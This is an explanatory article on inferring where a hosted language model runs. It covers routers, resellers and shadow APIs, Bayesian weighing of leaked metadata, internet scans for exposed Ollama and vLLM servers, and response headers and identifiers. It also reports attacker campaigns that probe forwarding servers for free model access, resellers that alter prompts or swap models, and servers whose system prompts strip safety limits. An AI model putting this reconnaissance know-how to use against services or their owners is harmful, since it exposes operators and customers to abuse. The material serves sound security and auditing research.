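# Inferring where an AI model is hosted or served from leaked metadata and residual data

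## What it means to ask where a model runs

Most people who use a large language model reach it over a network. The model runs on machines that belong to someone else, and the user sees an address, a model name and the answers. The model's deployment environment is the operator, hosting network, location, software and hardware used to serve it. Companies that sell access to models often leave part of this environment undisclosed. Outsiders can sometimes infer the missing details from technical labels on responses, data left in files and logs, or tiny numerical differences in the model's answers. How useful a clue is depends on which part of the environment is in question and how many companies handled the request.

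### The path of a request

A law firm might use a program to summarise contracts. For each contract, the program sends a prompt containing an instruction and the contract to an endpoint, the network address where a particular model accepts requests. In the simplest arrangement, the endpoint belongs to the provider, the company that runs the model on its machines and answers requests to it. Many requests reach the model by a less direct route.

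The firm may have signed up with a router, a service that takes requests through one interface and passes them to many providers. One such company, OpenRouter, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers, according to Rašić (2026), *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*. According to its developer guide, *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter normally compares the requested model's providers on price, speed, spare capacity, reliability and output quality, then picks one at random, favouring the best. Providers that compare badly still get a small share of requests so that OpenRouter can see whether they have improved, and a request that fails goes to another provider. Two identical requests a minute apart can therefore run at different companies. A customer can limit this by listing the only providers that may serve a request.

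Further along, a request may pass through a reseller, which sells access to a model and forwards requests to someone else's service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs", one of several names researchers use. An API (application programming interface) is the set of rules by which one program calls another. A shadow API sells access under its own credentials, gets around the original provider's regional limits and does not document where requests go. The group found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had shut down by the time of writing.

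A reseller can read a customer's request even though web traffic is encrypted. Transport layer security, the standard encryption method, protects each connection separately, so the reseller decrypts the request and sends it on over a new connection. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in *What the Middleman Delivers*, point out that a reseller can rewrite the instructions, choose a different model or edit the answer, and that it also controls the model name and usage figures returned to the customer. If several intermediaries handle a request, the customer may notice a problem but have no way to tell which of them caused it. A cryptographic check between the customer and the model would expose such changes, but Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces one.

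At the provider, the request enters the inference engine, the software that runs the trained model and returns its answers, such as vLLM, SGLang or Ollama. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) describes the engine and the layers beneath it. The engine groups requests into batches and keeps intermediate results in memory. It uses an attention backend, a library that computes how the model relates each part of a text to the rest. A chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the arithmetic. The answer then goes back through the same chain of companies, each of which can read it.

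### Five meanings of "where"

Someone who asks where the law firm's contracts went may be asking who operates the service, whose network hosts the machines, which country or data centre the machines are in, which inference engine runs the model, or which chip does the computing. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others, as is the case with Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic.

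Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers Claude through two products. AWS operates one of them, Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic operates the other, and AWS supplies its login, access control and billing, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Both products have addresses ending in api.aws, so a person who sees that ending can tell who owns the domain but not which company operates the service.

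The hosting network is also a separate question. When Claude Platform on AWS went on general sale in May 2026, AWS (2026) announced that customer data was processed outside the AWS security boundary. Anthropic now runs the product on AWS infrastructure, but it might still run inference outside AWS for workspaces (a customer's separate project areas) created before September 18, 2026. Two customers who call the same address can therefore reach different networks, depending on when each set up a workspace.

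An address also doesn't reliably show where a model runs. AWS addresses contain the name of a region, but AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists in-region, geographic and global inference for Bedrock, and with geographic or global inference, the answer may be computed in a different region from the one that receives the request. Anthropic's own default is also global. According to Anthropic's *Do you host your models on EU servers?*, the company may route business customers' traffic to countries in the US, Europe, Asia and Australia, but it stores the data in the US, so a request may be processed in one country and its data stored in another. A customer can restrict inference to the US, but Anthropic warns that this does not change where a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive processes data.

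Anyone can run the open-source engine vLLM on rented machines in almost any cloud, so knowing the engine does little to identify the operator. A model's name does not identify the chip either. According to a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025), Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) also lists smaller, specialised cloud companies as suppliers. The chip can affect the answers users receive. In late August and early September 2025, a misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers corrupted some answers from Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, but did not affect requests for the same models on other chips.

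The answers constrain each other somewhat. A Trainium chip would point towards Amazon's cloud, since Amazon designs it, whereas an NVIDIA GPU could be almost anywhere.

### Declared, leaked and measured evidence

Declared evidence is what a company states about its own service. For example, Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a field in Claude API responses, inference_geo, that gives the geography in which inference ran. Such evidence is exact and easy to collect, but its reliability depends on the company's honesty and its knowledge of its own suppliers. A router's declarations are mostly second-hand. OpenRouter lists which providers offer Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which a provider undertakes not to store prompts and answers after processing them, but the entries reflect the providers' own terms.

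Leaked evidence is information that reaches outsiders although nobody meant to publish it. Much of it is metadata, which describes a file, request or system rather than being its main content. For instance, a web server sends headers, short lines of technical information, before its answer, and one of them may name the server's software. Other leaks consist of residual data, which stays in files, memory, logs or storage after its purpose has ended. In November 2026, for example, the Chinese AI company MiniMax disclosed that its security monitoring had copied web links from customers' requests and kept them in a log (anoni.net community, 2026, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*). Some model servers are open to anyone who scans the internet for them. A customer can also provoke a leak by planting a unique link or fake credential in a prompt and waiting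 for someone to use it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, used this method to find breaches at three providers for the security company Dragos.

Measured evidence comes from the behaviour of the service. An investigator sends chosen requests, records the delays or the wording of the answers, and compares the pattern with that of known systems. A pattern that distinguishes one system from others is a fingerprint. Wimbauer and colleagues identified the engine, the attention backend and the type of GPU from text answers alone, though they first had to build a working copy of every candidate system. An operator can easily delete a header, but a fingerprint is much harder to remove. Conclusions drawn from fingerprints are uncertain, however. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match with a known fingerprint as evidence of which model answered, but not as proof, and they draw no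 conclusion about the cause when a service behaves differently from the official one.

Clues also differ in which part of the serving chain they describe. A header may come from the reseller's server and reveal nothing about the provider behind it. Delay accumulates across the whole chain. Numerical peculiarities arise where the model runs, so they can still be present in answers that a reseller passes on unchanged.

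### Weighing a clue

A clue counts in favour of a host to the extent that it is more common there than elsewhere. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, makes this exact. Write A for the hypothesis that host A runs the service and E for the clue. Then:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

Here P(A) is the probability of A before seeing the clue, P(E | A) is the probability of the clue if A is true, and P(A | E) is the probability of A after seeing the clue. P(E) is the overall probability of the clue, found by multiplying each candidate host's starting probability by the clue's frequency at that host and adding the products.

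In an invented example, a service is equally likely to run on any of four hosts, so each starts at 0.25. The service sends a header that appears on 90% of host A's services and 2% of services at the other three. The probability that the service runs on host A and sends the header is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. The probability that it runs on one of the other hosts and sends the header is 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015. Given the header, the probability of host A is therefore 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.015), or about 94%.

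That figure depends on the prior probability. If host A's prior were only 1%, the same header would give 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%. The figure also depends on the list of candidates, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hosts listed. If the investigator had overlooked a fifth host, with the same prior as each of the others and services that carry the header as often as A's do, adding it would lower A's probability to 48%.

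Treating clues with a common cause as independent is a subtler mistake. Suppose the service in the example sends another header with the same frequencies, 90% at host A and 2% elsewhere. If the two headers are treated as independent, the comparison is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 against 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.02, which gives host A a probability of 99.9%. But if the same software writes both headers, the second always appears with the first and adds no information, so the probability stays at 94%. Each additional clue should be weighted by its probability given the host and the clues already counted. Shared software is a practical concern, since 11 of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues catalogued ran on open-source redistribution software, mainly a package called OneAPI and its derivative NewAPI. Two such services might share a dozen quirks in their responses because they run the same package,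 which would be no evidence about who owns them.

Someone who controls a clue can also forge it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot User-Agent* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes traffic to a set of decoy servers from clients that called themselves GrokBot in a header, a name that suggests the AI developer xAI and its model Grok. The traffic came from six rented machines in Google's cloud, and whoever ran them was stealing access keys. Forgery weakens a clue by making it more common at the wrong hosts. In the invented example, if one in five services at the other three hosts copied A's header, the 94% would fall to 60%. Fingerprints can also be imitated. Wu and colleagues cite a technique, GhostPrint, that trains a weaker model to mimic the fingerprint of a stronger one. An investigator should therefore ask how hard the clue would have been to fake and who would have gained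 from faking it. A header that one line in a configuration file can change deserves less weight than its usual frequency suggests.

### Who wants to know

Attackers ask where a model runs so they can choose a target, and the country hardly matters for this purpose. If they know which inference engine a service uses, they can look up that engine's published security flaws. Wimbauer and colleagues point to recent critical flaws in vLLM and SGLang.

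Customers may want to check that they are getting the service they pay for. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) give the example of a buyer who pays for service on an NVIDIA H100, an expensive GPU, and cannot verify that the provider uses one. The provider might also keep the machines outside the agreed location or omit hardware protection for the data, and a middleman might present someone else's service as its own. Tests of resellers give buyers some reason for suspicion. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical exam questions and measured 83.8% accuracy through the official API, against about 37% through each of three shadow APIs. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten cheap resellers, and two of ten that charged the official price or more, because their answers differed from the official ones for at least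 one model. With so few services, the gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the answers could differ because of changed instructions or settings rather than a swapped model. Academic authors who use an unverified endpoint have a related worry, since their results may come from a different model than the one named in their paper.

Customers also want to know where their data goes. Every company on the chain can see the whole prompt, and as the anoni.net community notes, a setting such as zero data retention (ZDR) applies only to the company that receives the request. A law firm may therefore trust its router without knowing whether it can trust the reseller behind it.

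For regulators, where a model runs is a question of jurisdiction, and different rules use different meanings of "where". AWS recommends geographic inference to customers subject to data residency rules, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because the location of processing matters to them. Mainland China's interim measures on generative AI, which forbid providers to retain identifiable usage records unlawfully, apply based on where the service is offered, covering services available to the public within mainland China. Taiwan's guidelines for Executive Yuan staff prohibit entering confidential information into generative AI, but allow an exception for closed models on the agency's own premises once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. An auditor checking compliance with the Taiwanese guidelines needs to know who operates the model and which building it runs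 in, but not the make of the chip.

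## Model servers left open to the internet

Sometimes an investigator can find the machine that runs a model and query it directly. Many people run openly released models with Ollama, a free inference engine that normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, explains that changing one setting opens Ollama to the whole internet. Owners can also expose their servers without noticing. Ollama's documentation includes an example command for Docker, a common tool for running packaged software, and *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that this command makes the server reachable from other machines. Ollama's local interface has no login, so anyone who reaches it can list the models and use them.

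### How a scan finds a model server

A program that accepts connections listens on a port, a numbered channel at an internet address. Ollama listens on port 11434 by default. A scanner tries that port at one address after another and records which addresses accept a connection. The older address format, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for scanning companies to try them all. Investigators don't need to run their own scans, because search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys scan constantly and let users search the stored replies.

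An accepted connection shows only that some program is listening. Cisco researchers who searched for open model servers in 2025 give port 8000 as a default for vLLM, llama.cpp and LangChain, and ordinary web software often uses it too. To identify the program, the scanner sends a web request and compares the reply with known ones. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists characteristic replies for seven tools. Ollama's reply contains its own name, and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, returns an unusual error message. vLLM's reply is just "Not Found", so the researchers also look for the name vLLM elsewhere in the response.

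The title of a program's web page often contains the product's name. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for combinations of such features, for example the title "Open WebUI" with port 8080. Open WebUI is a web page for chatting with a model. When possible, they also matched the small icon that browsers show beside a page's title.

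The last step is a confirming query for the server's version or installed models. Xie and colleagues count a server as confirmed only if it returns information about its models. They checked 281.9 million devices with addresses in IPv6, the newer format, and confirmed only one Ollama server, partly because the devices were mainly routers and similar equipment, which rarely run models. An open port alone is weak evidence of a model server. If one unrelated device in a million accepted connections on port 11434, a search that stopped at the port would have produced about 280 false leads alongside the one real server.

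IPv6 has far too many addresses to try one by one, so researchers have to guess which ranges to scan. Servers reachable only over IPv6 are probably missing from most counts of exposed servers.

Searching only Ollama's default port, 11434, also misses servers. Censys scans all 65,535 ports, and its *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that over 25% of the Ollama servers it found were on other ports. Some used a neighbouring number such as 11435, which the researchers suspect was an attempt to hide the server.

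Researchers can also search for exposed servers by domain name. When a website obtains a certificate for encrypted connections, the authority that issues it normally records the site's name in public Certificate Transparency logs. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how the security company Intruder searched these logs for names beginning with "ai." or "llm.", plus names typical of popular AI tools. The search produced just over two million hosts, including more than 5,200 Ollama servers. This method misses servers whose names don't suggest AI, but each server it finds has a domain name that may lead to the owner. By contrast, more than 210,000 of the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found through FOFA had no valid domain.

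### What an open server reveals

One query to an open Ollama server returns each installed model's name, file size and number format, and another returns the models in memory. In April 2026, the security blogger insecurestack sent both queries to a sample of 254 servers in nine EU countries for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. At all hours, between 8% and 12% of the servers were in use when queried.

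A model's file size gives a rough idea of the hardware running it. The size depends mainly on how many parameters the model has (the numbers it learned in training). At 4 bits per parameter, the most common compression SentinelLABS found, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes (8 billion × half a byte), and one with 70 billion about 35. In Censys's data, about 87% of running models were 10 gigabytes or smaller, which many home computers can hold. Only 0.07% were larger than 500 gigabytes, which would require an expensive machine.

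Inferring the type of chip from a model's size is harder. Malware Patrol, a security company, suggests that even an 8-billion-parameter model likely needs a GPU, but an ordinary processor can run a 4-gigabyte model more slowly. The blogger insecurestack tries to infer the generation of GPU from the number format. In the sample, 17 servers used MXFP4, which the blogger takes as a sign of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and 13 used FP8_E4M3, taken as a sign of the H100 or H200. Software can convert both formats for chips that do not support them directly, so the format is only a hint.

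A model's name can help identify a server's owner. Most names are standard ones, such as llama3.2:3b, that thousands of servers share. But an owner who customises a model usually renames it, and the new name may include a company, a project or a task. For example, a model called "hartley-legal-contracts" (an invented name) would give an investigator a possible owner and a likely purpose to compare with the server's domain name or certificate. However, strangers can also add models to an open server, so the model might not be the owner's.

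Some researchers also talked to the models. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to the Ollama servers that listed a model. One reply came from an assistant connected to its owner's cloud management systems, and another offered help with anxiety and sleep problems. Censys asked models about their purpose, and one quoted a Bible verse in Portuguese. Some servers also expose the system prompt, which contains the instructions the owner sets for the model. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard instructions that remove safety limits.

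These replies reveal a server's purpose more often than its owner, and they can mislead. One server returned a system prompt to Censys that described the model as ChatGPT. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models have a default prompt with almost the same wording and can run on the server itself, so the prompt does not prove a connection to OpenAI's service.

### From an address to a hosting company

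An investigator can use the internet address of any server found in a scan to look up the company whose network it is on, such as Amazon or the German hosting company Hetzner. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks called autonomous systems, each with its own number. Public routing data show which autonomous system announces which block of addresses, and public registries name the organisation that holds each number. Commercial databases add a country and often a city, but these locations are less certain.

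SentinelLABS traced the 175,108 Ollama hosts it found to 4,032 autonomous systems in 130 countries. Virginia had 18% of the US hosts, probably because it has many cloud data centres, and Beijing had 30% of the Chinese hosts.

The estimated share of servers in people's homes depends on how one classifies the networks. SentinelLABS sorted hosts by network type and found 56% on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts into broader tiers, 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies and 32% were on telecom and residential networks. SentinelLABS regards both results as accurate. One possible reason for the gap is that telecom companies also connect offices and rent out servers. SentinelLABS could not assign a tier to 16% of hosts or a network type to 19%.

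A lookup identifies the company whose network the server uses, but not that company's customer. Censys found Ollama servers at Enzu and Peg Tech, which probably set them up for customers, but could not tell how much control those customers had. According to insecurestack, a student's project at Hetzner looks the same from the outside as a server that processes customer data for a regulated company.

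The address may also belong to an intermediary. Hou and colleagues attribute 88,257 of their services to Amazon, followed by Cloudflare, Akamai and Microsoft. Cloudflare and Akamai run content delivery networks, which accept requests for a website and can pass them to a server at another company. When that happens, the lookup identifies the delivery network but not where the model runs.

### Why the counts differ

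Published counts of open servers run from about 1,100 to more than 320,000. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted and for how long.

Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 services across 15 tools using FOFA on April 20, 2025. Ollama accounts for 155,423 of these and vLLM for 6,077. But 147,626, almost half, are user interfaces and developer tools, which may use a model that runs elsewhere or no model at all. These include 24,531 results for Jupyter Notebook, a general programming environment. A machine with both Ollama and Open WebUI could count twice. Some matches may also be wrong, although Hou and colleagues checked a sample by hand. For example, they searched for a chat program called Jan on port 3000, but Xie and colleagues give its default port as 1337. "Jan" is also a first name and short for January.

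SentinelLABS counted only Ollama servers and found 175,108 hosts over 293 days in 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). The total includes servers that were open only briefly, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so one computer could also appear as several hosts. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the 7.23 million observations. The overall average was about 24,700 observations a day, which would be roughly the number of hosts reachable at any one time if the scanners saw each available host about once a day.

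Counts for a single date are similar. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts. Over half were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70% of the Amazon hosts ran 49 or more services, while no host at Hetzner ran more than 26. A machine that seems to run dozens of unrelated programs is probably a decoy set up to attract and record attackers. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. If FOFA's index contained similar decoys, they may account for part of Amazon's lead in the count by Hou and colleagues.

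Shodan shows the steepest apparent growth. Cisco found 1,139 Ollama servers there in September 2025, and insecurestack found over 25,000 with the same query in April 2026. Most of this rise could be due to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month that Cisco found 1,139, so Shodan was probably missing most of the servers that existed. The insecurestack blogger accepts that Shodan has improved but argues that this cannot explain a 22-fold rise. Growth from the Censys figure is closer to 20%, although the two search engines identify servers differently. On May 11, 2026, longform.social compared Shodan and Censys and reported 25,000 to 30,000 servers.

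An estimate from the same month is ten times higher. The security company Cyera put the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000 when it announced a memory flaw in the software, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the other figures for a single date. It is closer to totals that cover many tools, such as the 294,000 addresses where Censys (2026) found at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025.

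The most recent count, also one of the lowest, comes from the security company Rapid7. Cornelißen reports that its scan for open AI servers on November 10, 2026 found 7,675 running Ollama. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that Rapid7 warned that exposure figures should leave out likely decoys. Rapid7's total is therefore better compared with the 10,600 hosts that Censys kept than with the 25,000 on Shodan, and the three figures should not be read as a rise followed by a collapse.

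| Source | Date | What the team counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | Services from 15 tools in FOFA | 320,102 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days in 2025 | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Ollama hosts | 21,100 |
| Censys | Same day | Ollama hosts without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| Cisco, reported by insecurestack | September 2025 | Ollama servers in Shodan | 1,139 |
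| Marr | After September 2025 | Ollama servers found through certificate logs | Over 5,200 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers in Shodan, same query as Cisco | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | November 10, 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

A reachable server may not answer prompts. Of the 10,600 hosts that Censys kept, about 1,500 (14%) replied to at least one of two prompts. Of these, 447 answered only one, and the researchers could not tell whether the other had timed out or the model had declined to answer it. Intruder got a reply from 1,652 servers, or 31% of those it tried. The teams drew different samples and used different tests. Intruder, for instance, prompted only servers that listed a model. The upward trend that Marr sees from 18% in Cisco's study to Intruder's 31% may therefore not be real.

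The share of servers found to require a login also depends on the test. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that the web server requires before it sends any page. Many of the others may have their own login. Intruder found more than 12,000 exposed Open WebUI pages, and only 24 of them let visitors in without logging in.

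Rankings by country are no more stable than the totals. Hou and colleagues counted almost twice as many services in the US as in China. In insecurestack's April 2026 results, Germany came third, behind China and the US. Rapid7 put Germany first with 1,306 servers, ahead of China with 1,130 and the US with 1,097. Removing decoys in American clouds could be enough to change the order, so these rankings are weak evidence about where people run models.

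### Servers that pass requests on

Even a confirmed server at a known hosting company may not be where the model runs. Across the servers that Intruder examined, 518 of the listed models were wrappers around commercial models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A wrapper forwards each prompt to the model company's own service, using the server owner's account. Someone who looked up the address of a server at Hetzner might therefore conclude that the model runs there, even though Hetzner hosts only the wrapper.

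The model's name helps show whether a server runs the model itself or gets answers from elsewhere. Anthropic does not release Claude for download, so a server that really offers Claude must get its answers from somewhere else. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their models, so a large enough machine could run one itself. The name could also be false, since anyone who controls the server can call a small open model "gpt-4o". File size is a useful check because a model that runs on the server has to take up space there. If a huge model is listed with a tiny file size, that suggests it runs on another machine.

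Ollama itself can also forward prompts. Models whose names end in ":cloud" run on Ollama's machines, and 79% of the servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one. These models work only if the server's owner has signed in. Rapid7 read the lists but sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in. One server may therefore offer some models that run on it and others that run in Ollama's cloud, and an investigator has to work out where each model runs. Cloud models also weaken the inference from number formats to chips. If insecurestack's sample included any, some of the formats may describe hardware in Ollama's data centres.

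LiteLLM is software that mainly forwards requests. It gives an organisation a single endpoint for models from many providers and stores the access keys for all of them. Censys (2026) found that the number of exposed LiteLLM servers had grown by 97% in nine months. Each of these servers is an intermediary, much like the routers and resellers that sell model access. Its list of models may indicate which providers it uses, but not which of their data centres handles a request.

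### Attackers who map endpoints

Open forwarding servers are valuable to attackers because they give free access to models that someone else pays for. GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Starting on December 28, two IP addresses probed more than 73 model endpoints, generating 80,469 sessions in eleven days. The requests used OpenAI and Google formats and specified models from every major developer. GreyNoise believes the attackers were looking for misconfigured forwarding servers that would let them use commercial models.

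The most common message was "hi", and another asked how many states there are in the US. GreyNoise thinks the questions were chosen to be bland so that the sender could learn which model answered without setting off an alarm. It traced one address to 1337 Services and the other to Pfcloud, and both addresses had a long record of attempts to exploit other software. GreyNoise concluded from this that a professional attacker was compiling a list of targets. As with the open servers, the addresses led to hosting companies and not to the people using them.

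In a separate campaign, visitors tried to make the decoys download a model from an address the visitors controlled. The outgoing connection would prove that a server acts on commands. The attempts came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of them shared one technical signature, so one tool probably made nearly all of them. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws.

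*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 newer decoys that the company Vectoral set up in late October 2026 to imitate Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests asked for model lists, versions or signs that the server was working, and only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate anything. Some of these visitors were presumably researchers taking the same kind of inventory as Rapid7 and Censys.

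Decoys like these also limit what a confirming query can prove, because a fake server can return a version number and a believable list of models. Some of Vectoral's visitors tested for this. The most common test was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep run away, with numbers that changed every time, so a decoy with a stored answer would get it wrong.

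## What addresses, response headers and delays reveal

Hosted model services normally require a login, so an investigator can't list their models as they could on an open Ollama server. But anyone can look up a service's domain name and see its certificate. A customer with an account also receives headers, identifiers and error messages, and can time the replies.

### Domain names and certificates

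Before connecting, a client looks up the service's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The address identifies a hosting network, as it does for a server found in a scan. DNS may also return an alias, a record that points one name to another. In an invented example, ai.hartley.example is an alias for a longer name that contains "eu-west-1" and ends in amazonaws.com. Amazon uses eu-west-1 for its region in Ireland, so the machine that accepts Hartley's requests is probably there.

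Large cloud companies put similar information into the addresses of their model services. AWS's *Inference using Anthropic Messages API* gives two address patterns for Bedrock, both of which contain the region. The newer pattern begins with "bedrock-mantle", which distinguishes it from Anthropic's own product on AWS, whose address also ends in api.aws. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* shows that regional addresses for Vertex AI, Google's platform for hosted models, begin with the location. Microsoft's addresses instead start with a name the customer chose, so an address such as hartley-legal.openai.azure.com (also invented) might identify the customer but doesn't give the region.

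As on Bedrock, the region in an address shows only where a request arrives, and some addresses don't include a region. Anthropic's instructions for using Claude on Google's platform include one such address and set the location to "global".

Outsiders see these names only when a program on the user's device contacts the model service directly. If the program sends everything to its maker's server first, they see only the maker's domain. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a tool that looks for direct contact to find unapproved AI programs on company computers. Its list of known names includes some that could mislead an investigator. The address api.openai-hk.com belongs to a forwarding service, not to OpenAI. OhMyGPT, another forwarding service, uses names under three domains, including hash070.com, which does not resemble its brand. The list also assigns an address ending in azure.com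 to GitHub Models, so the ending identifies the cloud but not the product.

When the connection opens, the server sends a certificate that lists the domain names it covers. If one certificate covers several names, they may have the same owner or the same hosting company. The issuer is a weaker clue. Amazon and Google issue certificates to their cloud customers, but customers can also get them elsewhere.

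Public certificate logs can reveal names that the owner never advertised, such as those of test servers. Intruder relied on these logs in its search for AI-related names. A log entry shows that someone obtained a certificate for a name, but the service may have closed since. Some owners use a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain and keeps individual names out of the logs.

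Names and certificates therefore mainly help identify the operator and the hosting network, and sometimes the region. They rarely help identify the inference engine or the chip.

### Response headers

A customer's first successful request returns headers along with the answer. Journey of the Geek's *Azure OpenAI Service* (May 2024) lists a full set from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. One header, x-ms-region, had the value "East US", which the blogger explains is the region of the Azure OpenAI instance (the customer's copy of the service) that received the call. A company that spreads its requests over several instances can use this header to see which one handled each request.

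Whether the model also ran in the eastern US depends on the type of deployment the customer bought. Microsoft processes prompts for a regional deployment in the chosen region. For a data zone deployment, it may process them anywhere in the zone, which is either the US or the EU, and for a global one, in any Azure region that has the model. Stored data stays in the chosen geography in every case. The header is therefore good evidence of where the instance is, but it shows where the model ran only if the deployment is regional.

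Two other headers in the same reply concern software. One is apim-request-id. APIM stands for Azure API Management, a Microsoft product that receives requests and passes them to other servers, and the blogger infers that Microsoft runs the models behind it. The other, azureml-model-session, contained "turbo-0301-57d7036d", which looks like a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo followed by an internal code. Neither header identifies the inference engine or the chip.

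Overshoot's *Region behavior* documents a more direct header, X-Overshoot-Region, which gives the region that served a request to the company's AI service, for example "us-west1". The spelling may also be a clue to the hosting network, because Google's region names have no hyphen before the number (us-east5) and Amazon's do (us-west-2). Overshoot's names follow Google's style, which suggests Google's cloud but doesn't prove it, since a company can call its regions whatever it likes.

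Other services give customers less information about where their requests are handled. In *Data Residency & Latency Effect*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer who wanted steadier response times could not tell from OpenAI's logs which region had handled a request. The customer then tried an address reserved for US processing and got an error.

Any server on the return path can add, change or remove a header. If a reseller's replies contained x-ms-region, the reseller would most likely be buying from Azure and forwarding the headers unchanged. A missing header would be weak evidence, since operators can easily delete headers.

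### Identifiers and version fields

Most services attach an identifier to each answer so that customers can report problems. The identifier's format can reveal which company's system created it. In the sample code in Google Cloud's *Generate text by using a Claude model from Anthropic*, the answer's identifier begins with "msg_vrtx_", and "vrtx" evidently stands for Vertex, Google's AI platform. A reseller that sold access to Claude and returned such identifiers would probably be buying from Google. Nothing readable in the identifier reveals the region, which was us-east5 for the sample request.

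Identifiers without a platform label are harder to interpret. The documentation of LiteLLM, the forwarding software, shows a request to Bedrock followed by a Claude answer whose identifier begins with "msg_01" and has no such label. But the answer looks like stock text, so it is poor evidence of what Bedrock returns. An investigator would do better to open an account with each cloud and collect real identifiers. The collection would need updating, because Anthropic warns in its documentation for batch requests that the format and length of identifiers may change.

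Sometimes two companies each add an identifier to a reply. AWS's sample code for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, prints both an AWS request identifier and an Anthropic one. Finding both in a reply would suggest that both companies had handled the request, though the investigator would first need to check that Bedrock doesn't return the same pair.

A model's internal name can reveal even more. In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer had routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays it and found the model identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an outgoing request. The identifier included the names of both the customer and the base model.

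The identifier did not name the model's host, but the publicity led to an answer. Cursor confirmed the Kimi base, and Moonshot said that the integration ran through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2* also describes the model as built on Kimi. These statements do not locate the data centre, but they show how a clue about the model can help someone looking for the host by narrowing the list of companies to ask.

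Some services also return a code that identifies the state of their systems. OpenAI calls it system_fingerprint and defines it as the backend configuration that the model runs with. xAI's *Fingerprint* describes a field of the same name almost identically, and Microsoft tells customers to watch it for changes that could alter the model's answers. The code consists of arbitrary characters, such as fp_b28b39ffa8, so investigators outside the company can't read an engine, chip or place from it and can only compare codes. If a reseller's answers carry a code that the official service also returned that day, this supports the reseller's claim to use that service, although the reseller could have copied the code.

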